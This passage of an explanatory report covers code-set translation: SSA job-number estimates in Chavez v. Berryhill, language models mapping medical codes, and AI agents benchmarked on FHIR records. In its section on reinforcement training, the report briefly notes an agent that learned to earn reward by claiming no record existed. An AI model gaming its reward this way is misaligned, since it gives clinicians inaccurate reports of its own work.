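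Equifax attached consumers' documents to the forms it sent to lenders, so a lender's employee could still have read them. In the Experian case, the CFPB alleges that consumers frequently send documents but that Experian's staff sometimes fail to attach them. There seems to be no published figure for how often disputes include documents. e-OSCAR's activity reports list an image number whenever a dispute has an attachment, so the companies could count the attachments. The count would not show whether anyone at the lender had opened them.

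Unlike a missing hospital alert, a failed credit dispute involves a person who knows about the error and can complain. Between January 2024 and June 2025, the CFPB received almost 4.8 million complaints about credit and consumer reporting. About 52% of the complaints it sent to the three bureaus concerned incorrect information or a poor investigation and came from people who said they had already tried to fix the problem with the bureau.

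These complaints are weak evidence about codes. The CFPB's *Annual report of credit and consumer reporting complaints* (2025) attributes part of their growth to credit repair companies and advice on social media. Equifax and TransUnion also often disagree with consumers about whether there was an earlier dispute. About 90% of consumers reported one, and Experian confirmed one at about the same rate, but Equifax did so in only about 37% of cases and TransUnion in about 30%.

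### Matching old job titles to new groups

The Social Security Administration (SSA) pays benefits to people whose disabilities prevent them from working. If a claimant cannot return to an old job or has never had one, the agency must show that other suitable jobs exist in significant numbers. At a hearing, a vocational expert estimates how many such jobs exist, and an administrative law judge decides the claim.

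Experts often choose suitable jobs from the *Dictionary of Occupational Titles*, which has 12,761 titles and dates mostly from 1991 or earlier. It describes the work but doesn't give the number of jobs, so experts get that from government employment statistics. These follow a newer list, the Standard Occupational Classification, whose groups are often much broader. The Social Security Administration's *SSR 24-3p*, a policy ruling that took effect in January 2025, mentions that the group for funeral directors matches one title in the older list, while the group for inspectors and testers matches 782.

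Many old job titles map to one newer group, and there are no source codes to go back to. The employment statistics count jobs only by the newer groups, so an expert has no official count for each old title and has to divide up the group's total.

The equal-distribution method assumes that every title in a group has the same number of jobs. If a group has N jobs and k titles, the estimate for each title is:

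Jobs per title = N / k

Suppose a group of cooks has 1,000 jobs under four titles: 850 pizza bakers, 70 people in each of two other jobs, and 10 chefs de froid, who make artistic cold displays for formal buffets. The method gives 250 jobs for each title. A claimant who could work only as a chef de froid would appear to have 25 times as many jobs available as exist, while the estimate for one who could work only as a pizza baker would be 600 too low.

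The total for the group is still correct, so the error disappears if the claimant can do all four jobs, but it is likely to be worst for people who can do only a few unusual ones. In a later opinion, the Seventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, called the assumption of equal numbers illogical. The court had earlier noted that six of the Dictionary's 28 titles for cashiers and tellers exist only in the racing industry. If every title had the same number of jobs, more than a fifth of all cashiers and tellers would work in racing.

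### Chavez v. Berryhill

Doctors diagnosed Kelly Chavez with a brain tumor in 2007, when she was 21, and she had five operations. She had never held a job and applied for disability benefits in 2010. The judge found that she could do only simple, routine work with many restrictions. A vocational expert testified that she could be a bench assembler, a domestic laundry worker or a hand packager, and estimated that the country had 108,000 jobs of the first kind, 306,000 of the second and 57,000 of the third.

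The expert had used the equal-distribution method. A software program, JobBrowser Pro, estimated there were only about 800 bench assemblers, so the expert's figure was 135 times as high. The code the expert gave for the third job, "hand packager", belongs in the Dictionary to "machine-pack assembler", a job that exists only in the artillery industry.

The judge asked the expert four times to justify the higher estimate for bench assemblers. The expert said it was "almost logical" that there were more than 800 and admitted doing no labor market surveys. The judge accepted the estimates anyway and denied the claim.

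In 2018, the Seventh Circuit overturned that decision and sent the case back for a new hearing. It held that the agency had to prove enough jobs existed, and that the judge had wrongly shifted this burden to Chavez by accepting the estimates because nothing contradicted them. The expert had criticized the software's estimate without giving a reason to trust the other one. The estimates for the three jobs totaled 471,000 positions, but this didn't help the agency because all three came from the same unreliable method.

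The court required experts to give "a reasoned and principled explanation" when a claimant challenges their estimates, but it did not ban the equal-distribution method or decide that 800 was the right number. The expert chose the method and the judge accepted the result, so the case does not show that software denied Chavez benefits. The only software mentioned produced the lower number, which would have helped her.

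The loss of detail was the same as in a medical crosswalk. In 2012, another federal appeals court had called it "information loss" from a "many-to-one mapping". Unlike with the broken hospital alerts, people noticed this loss. Chavez's lawyer objected at the hearing, and everyone involved knew the number was an estimate. The judge could ask how the expert had arrived at it, though the answers did not change the decision until the appeal.

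Two weeks after the ruling, an expert at another hearing still used the method to estimate that there were 469,000 industrial cleaners, as the Seventh Circuit recounts in a later opinion. In a third case before the Seventh Circuit, an expert claimed to weight each title by how common the job was but added that "there is no specific calculation". Weights can improve on an equal split if they come from good data, but a claimant cannot check weights that the expert does not disclose.

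### The 2025 change in policy

From 2000, SSA required its judges to find and resolve any conflict between an expert's testimony and the Dictionary. Its 2025 ruling dropped that requirement, partly because the newer statistics are organized so differently from the Dictionary. Experts can now avoid the crosswalk by taking both the job requirements and the job numbers from sources that use the newer groups. But a broad group may still include both jobs that the claimant can do and jobs that the claimant cannot.

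Experts who start from the Dictionary have to explain in general terms how they got from the old title to the number of jobs. SSA does not prescribe a method. The ruling includes an imaginary hearing about a claimant who could be a fast-food worker, one of six old titles that match a group with 3,325,050 jobs. Equal distribution would give:

3,325,050 / 6 = 554,175 jobs

The expert in the example estimates 1,300,000 instead, because fast-food workers are more common than the other five kinds of worker in the group. This estimate is probably more accurate than an equal split. But the expert supports the number only with experience, training, observation and familiarity with job market estimates, so another expert could not repeat the calculation.

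*Piemonte's Perspective*, a column for claimants' representatives, argues that the ruling implicitly tells judges to stop any questioning that is "more than superficial". The ruling directs judges to ask for an explanation if the expert gives none, but states that more detailed questions are not usually necessary. SSA expects a claimant's representative to challenge the estimate at the hearing. A claimant without a representative would have to know about the problem or depend on the judge to raise it.

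The ruling does not overturn Chavez, which rests on the legal requirement that substantial evidence support the agency's decisions. It also keeps the Dictionary as an accepted source. SSA began work on a replacement in 2008 and once expected to introduce it in 2020. But the agency still recognizes the Dictionary 35 years after its last significant update, according to *Vocational Testimony in Disability Adjudication*.

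## Language models as translators between code sets, 2023–2026

Vocational experts in disability hearings use their own judgment to match jobs between two lists that no table connects well. Since 2023, researchers have tested whether large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT, can supply similar judgment for medical codes. A model can use a code's description to suggest a translation even where no crosswalk exists. Its accuracy depends heavily on whether it has to recall the codes or can look them up.

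### Three ways to use a model

*Large language models as medical code selectors* (de Almeida, de Camargo and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of translating the complaint "chest pain" into the International Classification of Primary Care (ICPC-2), which has about 1,300 codes. ICPC-2 has separate codes for chest pain from the heart (K01), from muscles or bones (L04) and from the respiratory system (R01), and another for chest pain with no specified cause (A11). If a clinic's record contains only the words "chest pain", A11 is the safest choice, because the other codes add a cause that nobody recorded.

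In the simplest method, recall, the clinic gives the model the words "chest pain" and asks for the ICPC-2 code. The model is given no list of codes and generates its answer piece by piece, like any other text. It may produce A11, but it may also produce K01 or a code that doesn't exist.

With retrieval, a program first converts the complaint and every entry in the code set into vectors and finds the entries closest to the complaint. The model then chooses one of these candidates or returns no match. The candidates would probably include all four chest pain codes, so the model could compare their descriptions, but it could not choose A11 if the search had missed it.

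A model can also check the pairs in an existing crosswalk. Suppose the crosswalk links "chest pain" to both K01 and A11. The clinic submits each pair separately and defines a match, for example as a target code with the same meaning or a broader one. By that standard, the model should reject K01 and accept A11. This method can remove bad pairs but cannot add correct ones that the crosswalk lacks.

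### Recalling codes from memory

In December 2023, Soroush, Glicksberg and colleagues gave language models the official descriptions of billing codes and asked for the codes (*Large Language Models Are Poor Medical Coders*, 2024). The codes came from a year of records at New York's Mount Sinai Health System. GPT-4 did best, but it exactly reproduced only 45.9% of 7,697 ICD-9 codes, 33.9% of 15,950 ICD-10 codes and 49.8% of 3,673 procedure codes.

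Some models also gave the same wrong answer to many different questions. GPT-3.5 repeated its wrong ICD-10 codes an average of 93.6 times each, compared with 3.7 times for GPT-4. Nearly every model's most repeated procedure code was 84120, a urine test for porphyrins. These repetitions are accidental many-to-one mappings, so a rule that looked for 84120 would have found patients who had had various unrelated procedures.

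Later models still had trouble with recall. In *Profiling Hallucinations in Frontier LLMs for Entity Linking to Medical Ontologies*, Born, Kambhatla and colleagues (2026) marked phrases in hospital discharge summaries and asked three models for the SNOMED CT codes.

| Model | Correct answers | Answers that were not real codes | Distinct codes that were not real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 45% | 14% | 34% |
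| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 39% | 19% | 53% |
| GPT-5.2 | 30% | 14% | 38% |

Simple software can catch most of the invented codes. The last digit of a SNOMED CT code is a check digit calculated from the others, and in most of the tests it was wrong in more than 99% of the malformed codes. Other mistakes pass this check. About 4% of the distinct codes were real but retired, and some belonged to extensions of SNOMED CT made by Britain's National Health Service or the American company Kaiser Permanente. GPT-5.2 sometimes returned LOINC codes instead. For "MCV", a measure of red blood cell size, it returned the correct LOINC code in some cases and a code for tumor size in others.

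The researchers work for Emtelligent, which sells a competing tool, and they used a commercial tool to produce many of the reference answers. The models might have scored higher against independent answers. The count of invented codes doesn't depend on those answers, because anyone can check whether a code exists in SNOMED CT. By the time the paper appeared in November 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic had released newer models, which may recall codes better.

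### Choosing from a list

De Almeida and colleagues compared coding with and without search results on 437 Brazilian Portuguese expressions that people had typed into a search engine for ICPC-2. Without search results, GPT-4o had an F1 score of 0.43. Automatically taking the first search result, without a language model choosing among them, scored 0.80. GPT-4.5, the best of 33 models, scored 0.87 when it chose from the search results. Most of the improvement therefore came from the search, though 28 of the models scored higher than the first result alone.

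A poor search can make the translation worse. When Born and colleagues gave their three models candidates from SNOMED CT, GPT-5.2 invented no codes and the two Claude models invented one each. But the F1 score of Claude Opus 4.6 fell from 61% to 23% in this test, in which it also had to find the phrases to code. The search returned only five candidates for each phrase and compared the phrase with SNOMED CT's formal names, which may look nothing like the abbreviations common in hospital notes, such as "RDW". The researchers had not tried to optimize the search. By contrast, *Training a Large Language Model for Medical Coding* (2026) cites earlier research in which models with lookup tools found ICD-10 codes for single terms almost perfectly.

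Retrieval also works badly when none of the candidates is right. In the Brazilian test, the first ten search results contained no suitable code for 16% of the expressions. Models seldom answered that nothing fitted, and one chose a code for an unintelligible expression. Of the wrong choices the researchers analyzed, 35% were for expressions too vague to have a suitable code. In another 49%, the list contained a suitable code but the model chose a different one, and in the remaining 16% the search had missed the right code. A crosswalk can leave blanks that a programmer can count where codes have no equivalent, but a forced choice looks like any other translation.

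Translating one whole code set into another is harder because a code may need several targets. ICD-9 code 065.8, for certain mosquito-borne fevers, corresponds to both dengue hemorrhagic fever and chikungunya in ICD-10. In *Managing Map Cardinality in Automatic Disease Classification Mapping*, Purja Pun, Basilakis and colleagues (2026) therefore let a small model, Qwen3-8B, select any number of candidates as matches. They compared its choices with official mappings for digestive, infectious and respiratory diseases.

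| Translation | Share of chosen pairs in the official mapping | Share of official pairs found |
|---|---|---|
| ICD-9 to ICD-10, US versions | 63–71% | 75–85% |
| Australian ICD-10 to ICD-11 | 47–58% | 64–76% |

Some disagreements were minor. When the model chose a broad category, the official target was a more detailed code within it in 11% to 37% of cases, depending on the test. The official mappings are also imperfect. The ICD-9 comparison used the GEMs, which contain many approximate matches, and the researchers built the ICD-11 comparison by joining two sets of tables. But they left out codes whose only official targets were in a different chapter, which made the task easier.

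### Judging pairs from a crosswalk

Kokash, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Ontology- and LLM-based Data Harmonization for Federated Learning in Healthcare*, used a model to filter a crosswalk for research on drugs taken during pregnancy. They had 1,162 ICD-10 codes and needed equivalents in MONDO, a list of diseases, or the Human Phenotype Ontology (HPO), which describes abnormalities such as an unusual facial feature. Few direct links existed, so they went through SNOMED CT:

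ICD-10 code → SNOMED CT code → MONDO or HPO term

The route through SNOMED CT produced 7,787 candidate pairs for 800 of the codes and none for the other 362. SNOMED CT had no link to 192 of those 362 ICD-10 codes. It had links to the other 170, but neither MONDO nor HPO had links to the corresponding SNOMED CT codes.

The researchers told GPT-4o to accept terms with the same or a broader meaning and to reject narrower ones. It accepted only 14.7% of the pairs. This route connects ICD-10's many catch-all codes to large numbers of detailed terms. The code for "other specified congenital malformation syndromes", for example, led to 329 terms. Translating it as any one syndrome would give the patient a diagnosis that no doctor had made, so a careful filter should have a low acceptance rate.

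The team also tried a vector search that returned up to three terms for each code. It produced 3,129 pairs, of which GPT-4o accepted 42.3%. The two methods suggested at least one term in common for only 475 of the 1,162 codes, so each found candidates that the other missed.

A medical doctor then checked random samples from both methods. The doctor and the model agreed on 91% of 915 pairs from the SNOMED CT route and 78% of 728 pairs from the vector search. The higher figure is less impressive than it looks. If the doctor accepted about 15% of the SNOMED CT pairs, as the model did, a program that rejected everything would have agreed with the doctor 85% of the time. Kappa corrects for agreement by chance:

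κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If the doctor and the model accepted pairs at the same rate, chance agreement would be about 75% for the SNOMED CT pairs and 51% for the others. Kappa would then be about 0.64 and 0.55, respectively, a much smaller gap than the one between the raw agreement rates of 91% and 78%.

Overall agreement also doesn't show how many of the accepted pairs were right, which matters more to someone who will use only those pairs. In a related test, the same team used vector search to find terms for short, free-text descriptions of pregnancy outcomes, and the doctor reviewed all 1,401 pairs. The model accepted 98 pairs that the doctor rejected, and rejected 18 that the doctor accepted. In 57 of the 98, the suggested term was related but too narrow, and in 27 it was a different disease.

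Some of these mistakes involved a single word or number. The model accepted "acquired laryngomalacia" for "congenital laryngomalacia", a softness of the tissue above the vocal cords, although the study was about harm before or around birth. It also matched a newborn's health score at one minute with a score of one at ten minutes. The doctor made mistakes too, and after the researchers clarified the instructions, withdrew 11 of the 18 acceptances that the model had rejected.

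### Comparisons with human mappers

People also disagree about which code matches a term. In *Developing a SNOMED CT–Based Value Set to Document Symptoms and Diagnoses*, two people mapping 827 terms disagreed on 139 of them before discussing their choices. They eventually decided that 39 terms had no match. A model that disagrees with one person is therefore not always wrong, and a fair test needs reference answers that several people have agreed on.

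Lee, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Development and Validation of Human-AI Collaborative Workflow in SNOMED CT Mapping*, tested a SNOMED CT mapping tool on 2,261 short texts from a hospital in Seoul. The tool used GPT-4 Turbo to translate Korean and expand abbreviations, then searched SNOMED CT for the 20 closest codes. Three professional mappers coded the texts without the tool and, about four months later, with it.

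| Method | First code correct | Total time per mapper | Overlap between mappers' choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool alone | 70.1% | – | – |
| Mappers alone | 83.7% | 59.2 hours | 0.92 |
| Mappers with the tool | 86.8% | 27.3 hours | 0.64 |

Every mapper became slightly more accurate with the tool, but the overlap between their codes fell sharply. Overlap is the number of codes that two mappers both chose for a text, divided by the number that either chose. Lee and colleagues suggest that the tool showed mappers several valid codes and the mappers chose different ones. Some of the difference may come from how many codes each recorded. With the tool, one mapper entered 3,723 codes, while the others entered 2,634 and 2,540. If those mappers worked at different hospitals, a rule based on one particular code could select different kinds of patients at each.

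The time saving is less certain than the table suggests, because the mappers reported their own times without the tool, while software recorded their times with it, and they had already seen the texts before they used the tool. The test also used an older model. It could not measure what happens when no code fits, because the reference panel assigned a broader code whenever SNOMED CT had no exact match.

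### Why an average can hide important errors

A model's average accuracy depends on which codes the test includes and how often. If pᵢ is the share of records with code i and aᵢ is the model's accuracy on that code, then:

Average accuracy = Σ pᵢaᵢ

Suppose a hospital uses a language model to translate the codes in 10,000 records, 100 of which have a code for a rare disease. The model translates 99% of the other records correctly but mistranslates the rare disease code every time. Its accuracy is 98%, but a rule that looks for the rare disease in the translated records misses every patient who has it.

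Research by Soroush and colleagues shows that accuracy can depend on how heavily a test weights common codes. Half of the ICD-10 codes in their full test had appeared nine times or fewer in a year of hospital records, and GPT-4 gave an exact match for 34% of the full list. The team also tested a sample of 200 codes that favored common ones, with a median of 1,735 uses. On that sample, GPT-4 gave a code with the same or an equivalent meaning 78% of the time. The looser definition of a correct answer explains part of the difference, but exact matches were also more frequent for common codes.

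Rarity had a much weaker effect in the 2026 SNOMED CT test. Born and colleagues found a correlation of only −0.04 between how common a concept was and how often the models invented a code for it. The models invented codes slightly more often for detailed concepts than for general ones. These correlations cover only invented codes, so they miss errors where a model gives a real code for the wrong concept, such as translating a rare disease as a common one.

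Routine cases can also hide weaknesses. *Comparison of proprietary and fine-tuned large language models for multi-label classification* reports an F1 score of 88.6% for assigning billing codes to a full set of radiology reports, but 70.3% on a smaller sample chosen to be more challenging. *An ambiguity taxonomy for evaluating large language model performance* (2026) found a similar pattern when models answered questions for a medical registry from patients' original records. The models matched the human consensus 89.6% of the time overall, but accuracy ranged from 12% to 100% among the 157 questions with enough cases to compare. Accuracy averaged 96% on questions about medications and whether an event had occurred, but 62% on questions about when an event happened. A rule that depends on whether a stroke came before or after an operation would rely on the less accurate answers about timing.

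Averages also count every mistake equally, whether or not it changes a rule's decision. Confusing two kinds of vomiting may not affect a study of birth defects, but translating "congenital" as "acquired" could exclude a baby from the study.

The scoring method can count such a change as correct. In the ICPC-2 test, an expression could have several acceptable codes, and de Almeida and colleagues consider all four chest pain codes relevant to "chest pain". A model that always chose K01 (heart pain) would therefore score as well as one that chose A11 (chest pain with no specified cause). If a clinic sent everyone coded as having heart pain for an urgent test, using the first model would lead it to send many people whose pain had no known cause.

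### Repeated runs and new versions

A language model can give different answers to the same question. Most of these studies provide little evidence on how often this happens with codes. De Almeida and colleagues ran each model once, using settings that reduce random variation, and warned that another run might give different results. Purja Pun and colleagues also ran their test once, citing their earlier work in which the same model's answers to similar questions varied very little.

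Stable overall accuracy does not show that a model translates each code the same way every time. Soroush and colleagues tried five levels of randomness on 100 codes and found no meaningful difference in overall accuracy. But two runs that each translate 80 of 100 codes correctly can disagree on 40 of them if their mistakes fall on different codes. To find out whether its mapping is stable, a hospital has to compare the individual codes from each run as well as the totals.

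Replacing a model with a newer version can change the codes it assigns. Between the March and November 2023 versions of GPT-4, exact matches for ICD-10 rose from 27.5% to 33.9%, so at least 1,000 of the 15,950 codes must have received a different answer. Accuracy improved overall, but a hospital that translated new records with the later version would have had the same kind of break in its data as after a vocabulary update, without release notes listing the affected codes.

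### Fixed mappings and original text

Some developers expect models to reduce the need for crosswalks by reading the doctor's original note. Their best argument is that the note may contain details missing from the code, such as the type of diabetes in a patient with a diabetic coma. The 89.6% agreement in the registry study is good evidence that models can extract many such facts, but its results for event timing show that they cannot do so reliably for all of them.

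Another reason to use models is that existing crosswalks have gaps. Tan, Gonçalves and colleagues (2024) found in *Implications of mappings between ICD clinical diagnosis codes and Human Phenotype Ontology* that UMLS linked only 2.2% of ICD-10 codes to HPO. The code for acute respiratory failure with low oxygen, which 2,514 patients at a Boston hospital had, was not linked, although a simple search of HPO found a close match, "respiratory failure". Some gaps don't need filling, because many of the common unlinked codes describe contact with the health system, which HPO is not meant to cover.

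Models can also help find mistakes in human work. The reference answers in the ICPC-2 test accepted only one of two codes, recreational use and substance abuse, for the expression "drug use". The model DeepSeek-R1 described both as plausible in its written reasoning, and de Almeida and colleagues concluded that the reference was wrong.

Supporters of fixed mappings want a table that people can inspect and every program shares. Dennis (2026), in *Healthcare's Semantic AI Blind Spot*, argues that each model should not have to work out the meaning of medical data for itself, and that the shared mappings should remain separate from the models that use them. Dennis is the chief science officer of Kythera Labs, which sells this kind of product. Born and colleagues, who also have a product to sell, recommend connecting language models to specialized coding tools.

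*MTDiag* (2026), which describes a medical dataset, stopped using a medical language model to assign UMLS identifiers because the model invented them. The paper argues that a model learns patterns in text and does not store a particular version of a database. *Synthetic Hospital* (2026), which describes another medical dataset, let a model suggest diagnoses but discarded its SNOMED CT codes. Its software first looks for an exact match to the diagnosis name, then tries an official map from ICD-10, and uses approximate matching only for what remains.

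A fixed mapping always translates a code the same way, so an error affects every patient with that code, but a reviewer who finds it can correct it for everyone. A model that reads each note separately may make less uniform mistakes, but a reviewer has to check patients' records one by one to find them.

A language model can help write a mapping table rather than replace it. Purja Pun and colleagues expect terminology experts to review their model's suggestions before anyone uses them, and then to reuse the finished map. Their tests on three chapters took almost 44 hours, but the work would rarely need repeating because changes between major versions of ICD are rare. Such a map would be as easy to inspect as a handmade one and would not change whenever a company updated its model.

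## AI agents that read and write coded records, 2025–2026

The language models in the coding tests only had to return a code. An AI agent uses a language model to carry out a task in several steps, choosing each step after seeing the result of the last one. In a hospital, an agent might search a patient's record, decide that a blood test is overdue and order it. A wrong code can then affect the patient's care before anyone has seen the code. Researchers have tested such agents on stored copies of real records and on simulated ones.

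### How an agent works on a FHIR record

FHIR divides a record into small linked entries called resources, each with a type. A Condition holds a diagnosis, an Observation a test result or measurement, an Encounter a visit, and a MedicationRequest a drug order. A MedicationRequest does not always contain the drug's name, because it can point to a separate Medication resource instead.

Suppose a clinic has an agent that makes sure patients on lithium, a drug for bipolar disorder, have regular blood tests. For each patient, it would go through these steps:

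| Step | What the agent does | Where codes come in |
|---|---|---|
| Search | Requests the patient's drug orders and test results | The agent chooses a resource type and often a code to search for |
| Follow references | Opens the Medication resource that a drug order points to | The drug's code and name may appear only there |
| Reason | Works out whether the patient still takes lithium and when the last test was | Status codes show whether an order is active and whether a result is final |
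| Write | Orders a blood test | The agent chooses the code that tells the laboratory which test to run |

Someone may also have translated the codes earlier, when the hospital converted its records to FHIR. FHIR standardizes how systems exchange records, but two hospitals can still record the same fact with different codes, fields or resource types (Knorr, Müller and colleagues, 2026, *Reinforcement Learning for Tool-Calling Agents in Fast Healthcare Interoperability Resources (FHIR)*). A faulty search can return an empty list without an error message, and the agent then has to decide whether the patient has no such record or the search missed it.

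### Answering questions about hospital patients

*FHIR-AgentBench* (Lee, Bach and colleagues, 2025) tested agents on 2,931 questions from clinicians about individual patients' records in MIMIC-IV, such as when a patient last had a phosphate test. Patients had about 9,000 resources each on average, far too many for the models to read at once, so the agents had to search.

The researchers compared five designs using OpenAI's o4-mini model. Some agents could search only once, while others could search again after seeing the results. In one design, the agent wrote its own search, including any codes. In the others, it named a resource type and received every resource of that type for the patient. Two designs also let the agent write and run short Python programs to sort and count the results.

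| Design | Needed resources found | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| One search, written by the agent | 43% | 25% |
| One search by resource type | 58% | 22% |
| One search by resource type, with Python | 58% | 33% |
| Repeated searches by resource type | 71% | 20% |
| Repeated searches by resource type, with Python | 68% | 50% |

Three other models scored 44% to 47% with the best design. The correct answer to about 24% of the questions was that the patient had no matching record. An agent that always gave that answer would have scored about as well as the three weakest designs.

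The best design answered 79% of questions about visits correctly, but only 37% of those about test results and measurements and 14% of those about drugs. Lee and colleagues describe several individual mistakes:

| Question | Correct answer | Agent's answer | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| How often did staff record ostomy output (waste from a surgical opening) since a given date? | 68 | 0 | The agent searched procedures, but the hospital stores these as observations |
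| When was the patient's respiratory rate first below 23 today? | 2 a.m. | None found | The agent searched for LOINC code 9279-1, but the records use the local code 220210 |
| How often did doctors prescribe famotidine during the last visit? | 1 | 0 | The agent did not follow the reference to the drug's name |
| How many hemoglobin tests did the patient have since July? | 2 | 3 | The agent matched the word "hemoglobin" instead of code 51222 |
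| How often did the patient come to the hospital in the past year? | 1 | 2 | The agent counted an outpatient visit |

The respiratory rate and hemoglobin errors both concern codes, but they call for opposite remedies. In the respiratory rate case, the agent relied on a standard code that the hospital did not use, and its design allowed only one search. It would have found the measurement by reading the labels. In the hemoglobin case, the agent relied on a label and counted an extra result that contained the right word but was a different test.

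The ostomy and famotidine errors came from the way FHIR organizes records. The last error was mainly one of interpretation, although checking the visit's class code would have prevented it. Lee and colleagues do not report how common each kind of error was. In three of the five examples, the agent wrongly found nothing, and its answer looked the same as a correct answer for a patient with no such record.

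### Training an agent on one server

An agent can learn where a particular hospital keeps its data. Knorr and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on questions from FHIR-AgentBench. The model tried each question eight times, and a second language model marked each answer right (1) or wrong (0). The training then made the steps in successful attempts more likely and those in failed attempts less likely, according to this score:

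Advantage = (mark for this attempt − average mark for the eight) / standard deviation of the eight marks

If all eight attempts succeed or all eight fail, every mark equals the average, so the model learns nothing from the question. Leaving out such questions raised final accuracy from 62% to 77%. Before training, the model had answered 20% of the 424 test questions correctly. Much larger models did better than that without special training, but the best, GLM-5, reached only 59%.

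The researchers concluded that the trained agent had learned this server's conventions. It found laboratory results by matching the display text, but it still didn't reliably follow references from drug orders to drug names. Early in training, it learned to report that no record existed, which was the easiest way to earn a reward. It improved only later on questions that required data.

All of the records came from the same 100 patients on one server, so the 77% does not show how well the agent would do at a hospital with different codes, or at the same hospital after its codes changed. Training could make an agent more dependent on the current labels. If the laboratory renamed "hemoglobin" as "Hgb", a learned search for the old word might find nothing, but the researchers did not test this. The reward depended on the answer and its format, so an agent could earn it for correctly reporting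 that no record existed even if its search had failed.

### Tasks that end in an order

Unlike answering a question, placing an order changes the record. MedAgentBench, an early test of both, had 300 tasks written by physicians. The best model initially completed 70% of them, according to Stanford HAI's *Stanford Develops Real World Benchmarks for Healthcare AI Agents*. Most of the tasks took a single step, such as looking up one result or placing one order.

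*PhysicianBench* (Liu, Mohiuddin and colleagues, 2026) used much longer tasks, adapted from 100 cases in which a primary care doctor had asked a specialist for advice. The patient records were altered versions of real Stanford records. A task took 27 tool calls on average and could require the agent to review test results, choose a treatment, place orders and write a plan. The tasks had 670 checkpoints in total, and an agent passed a task only if it met every checkpoint for that task.

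GPT-5.5 did best of the 12 models, completing 46% of tasks on an average attempt. Claude Opus 4.6 came second with 32%, and the best open model, DeepSeek V4-Pro, completed 19%. Newer models may do better. The researchers sorted the failed checkpoints into four categories:

| Category | Meaning | Average share for the 12 models | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data retrieval | The agent did not find or report the necessary data | 12% | 10% |
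| Clinical reasoning | The agent's interpretation or decision was wrong or incomplete | 50% | 43% |
| Action execution | An order was wrong or missing | 19% | 19% |
| Documentation | The written plan left out something necessary | 18% | 28% |

These categories do not separate coding errors from other failures. A wrong code could cause a failure in retrieval or in an order, and the error could then carry into the written plan. For the two best models, most failures in the action category were unrelated to codes, because the agent described the right order in its notes but never placed it.

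The agents had to supply a code when they ordered a test or referral, but only a name when they ordered a drug. A hospital with the same arrangement would need other software or a pharmacist to match the name to a drug code, which would add another translation after the agent has finished.

### The adrenal case

One case shows how hard it can be to separate coding errors from reasoning errors. A 69-year-old woman had secondary adrenal insufficiency, in which the adrenal glands make too little cortisol because they no longer receive the right signals from the brain. In the primary form, the glands are damaged. Her doctors attributed her condition to long-term steroid eye drops and opioids.

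An agent running on Claude Opus 4.6 retrieved a patient's diagnosis as ICD-10 code E27.40, "Adrenal insufficiency, unspecified". It later searched for E27.4 and found nothing, apparently because the server matched only exact codes. A search for E03 also returned nothing, although the record contained E03.9, for hypothyroidism. The agent still had both diagnoses because it had already downloaded the full list.

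The agent also found a doctor's note of "known secondary adrenal insufficiency" and called it "very informative". But in its final plan, the agent wrote that the woman most likely had the primary form, mainly because her level of renin, a kidney enzyme, was high. It recommended fludrocortisone, a drug for primary adrenal insufficiency that she did not need and that could have raised her blood pressure. The plan also mentioned a referral to a heart specialist, which the agent never ordered. Liu and colleagues report on their project page that the agent passed two of the six checkpoints.

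The researchers count the absence of E27.40 from the plan as a retrieval failure. Including it would not have corrected the diagnosis, because that "unspecified" code covers both forms. The agent had read the necessary detail in the note, so its most serious mistake was in reasoning.

### A status code with an unexpected name

In ordinary English, a visit that has ended is "completed", but in version R4 of FHIR its status code is "finished", and "completed" is not a valid visit status. Cuturrufo, Ghosh and colleagues at Oracle Health AI used this mismatch in *PatientFlowSynth*, published in November 2026, to measure how much a single code can matter.

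Researchers asked agents questions such as whether a patient had received a vaccine at the most recent completed visit. The agent had to decide whether the record supported the claim, refuted it, contained conflicting evidence or had too little evidence. The researchers made several versions of each simulated patient's record, so the same question had a different correct answer in each. To succeed, an agent had to give the right answer, cite the right resources and search completely.

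Half of the attempts used the word "completed" without explanation. The other half added that FHIR records such a visit as "finished".

| Model | Success without the explanation | Success with it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 40.7% | 51.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 35.9% | 80.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 64.1% | 65.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 18.2% | 14.6% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 8.9% | 10.3% |

The models did not all answer questions about the same patients, so the rows are not directly comparable. The changes for the last three models were small enough to be due to chance. Qwen3.8-27B found the right visit more than 99% of the time without help, so its low score must have had other causes.

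The explanation raised GPT-5.6 Luna's overall score but made the agent worse at identifying cases where the record contained too little evidence to support or refute the main claim. Of 900 such cases, it correctly identified 49% without the explanation but only 29% with it. In the same cases, it found the right visit 73% of the time without the explanation and 100% of the time with it.

Many of the earlier correct answers seem to have been lucky, because the agent had failed to find the visit and reported that there was too little evidence, which happened to be the right answer. Once it could find the visit, it often misinterpreted the records there. When it found the visit both times, its accuracy barely changed. A hospital that tested only the final answers could therefore mistake a failed code search for good judgment.

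In another test, Cuturrufo and colleagues used edited records from 74 real patients and told the agents how to interpret each relevant status code. Success rose from about 63% to 97% for GPT-5.6 Luna and 99% for GPT-5.6 Terra. The two models recognized missing evidence in only one of 296 attempts without these rules, and in every attempt with them. The researchers also wrote the rules that decided which answers were correct, so the test measures how well an agent follows given definitions. It suggests that many apparent reasoning errors came from not knowing what the codes were supposed to mean.

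Partial definitions could cause errors. One note explained which status codes made a laboratory result usable but left out that the result also needed a value. Given this note, GPT-5.6 Luna wrongly reported support for the claim in 15 of 32 cases where evidence was missing, compared with 3 of 32 when given an irrelevant note of the same length.

### What the tests keep fixed

None of these benchmarks, including FHIR-AgentBench and PhysicianBench, changes a code set or crosswalk partway through a task. The different chart versions in *PatientFlowSynth* change a patient's evidence but not the meanings of the codes. *EHR-RobustGym* (2026) tests whether agents decline to answer when records are missing or values conflict. A bad translation could cause these problems, but the benchmark does not include a change of codes.

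Other researchers have changed the names and structure of a database before the agent starts, without changing the facts in it. In *M4Bench* (Ill, Al Attrach and colleagues, 2026), agents wrote programs to calculate clinical measures, such as severity scores, from intensive care records. A guide to the clinical rules and the database's item codes improved their results. The agents kept 86% of that improvement after the names in the database were disguised, and 70% after the tables were reorganized.

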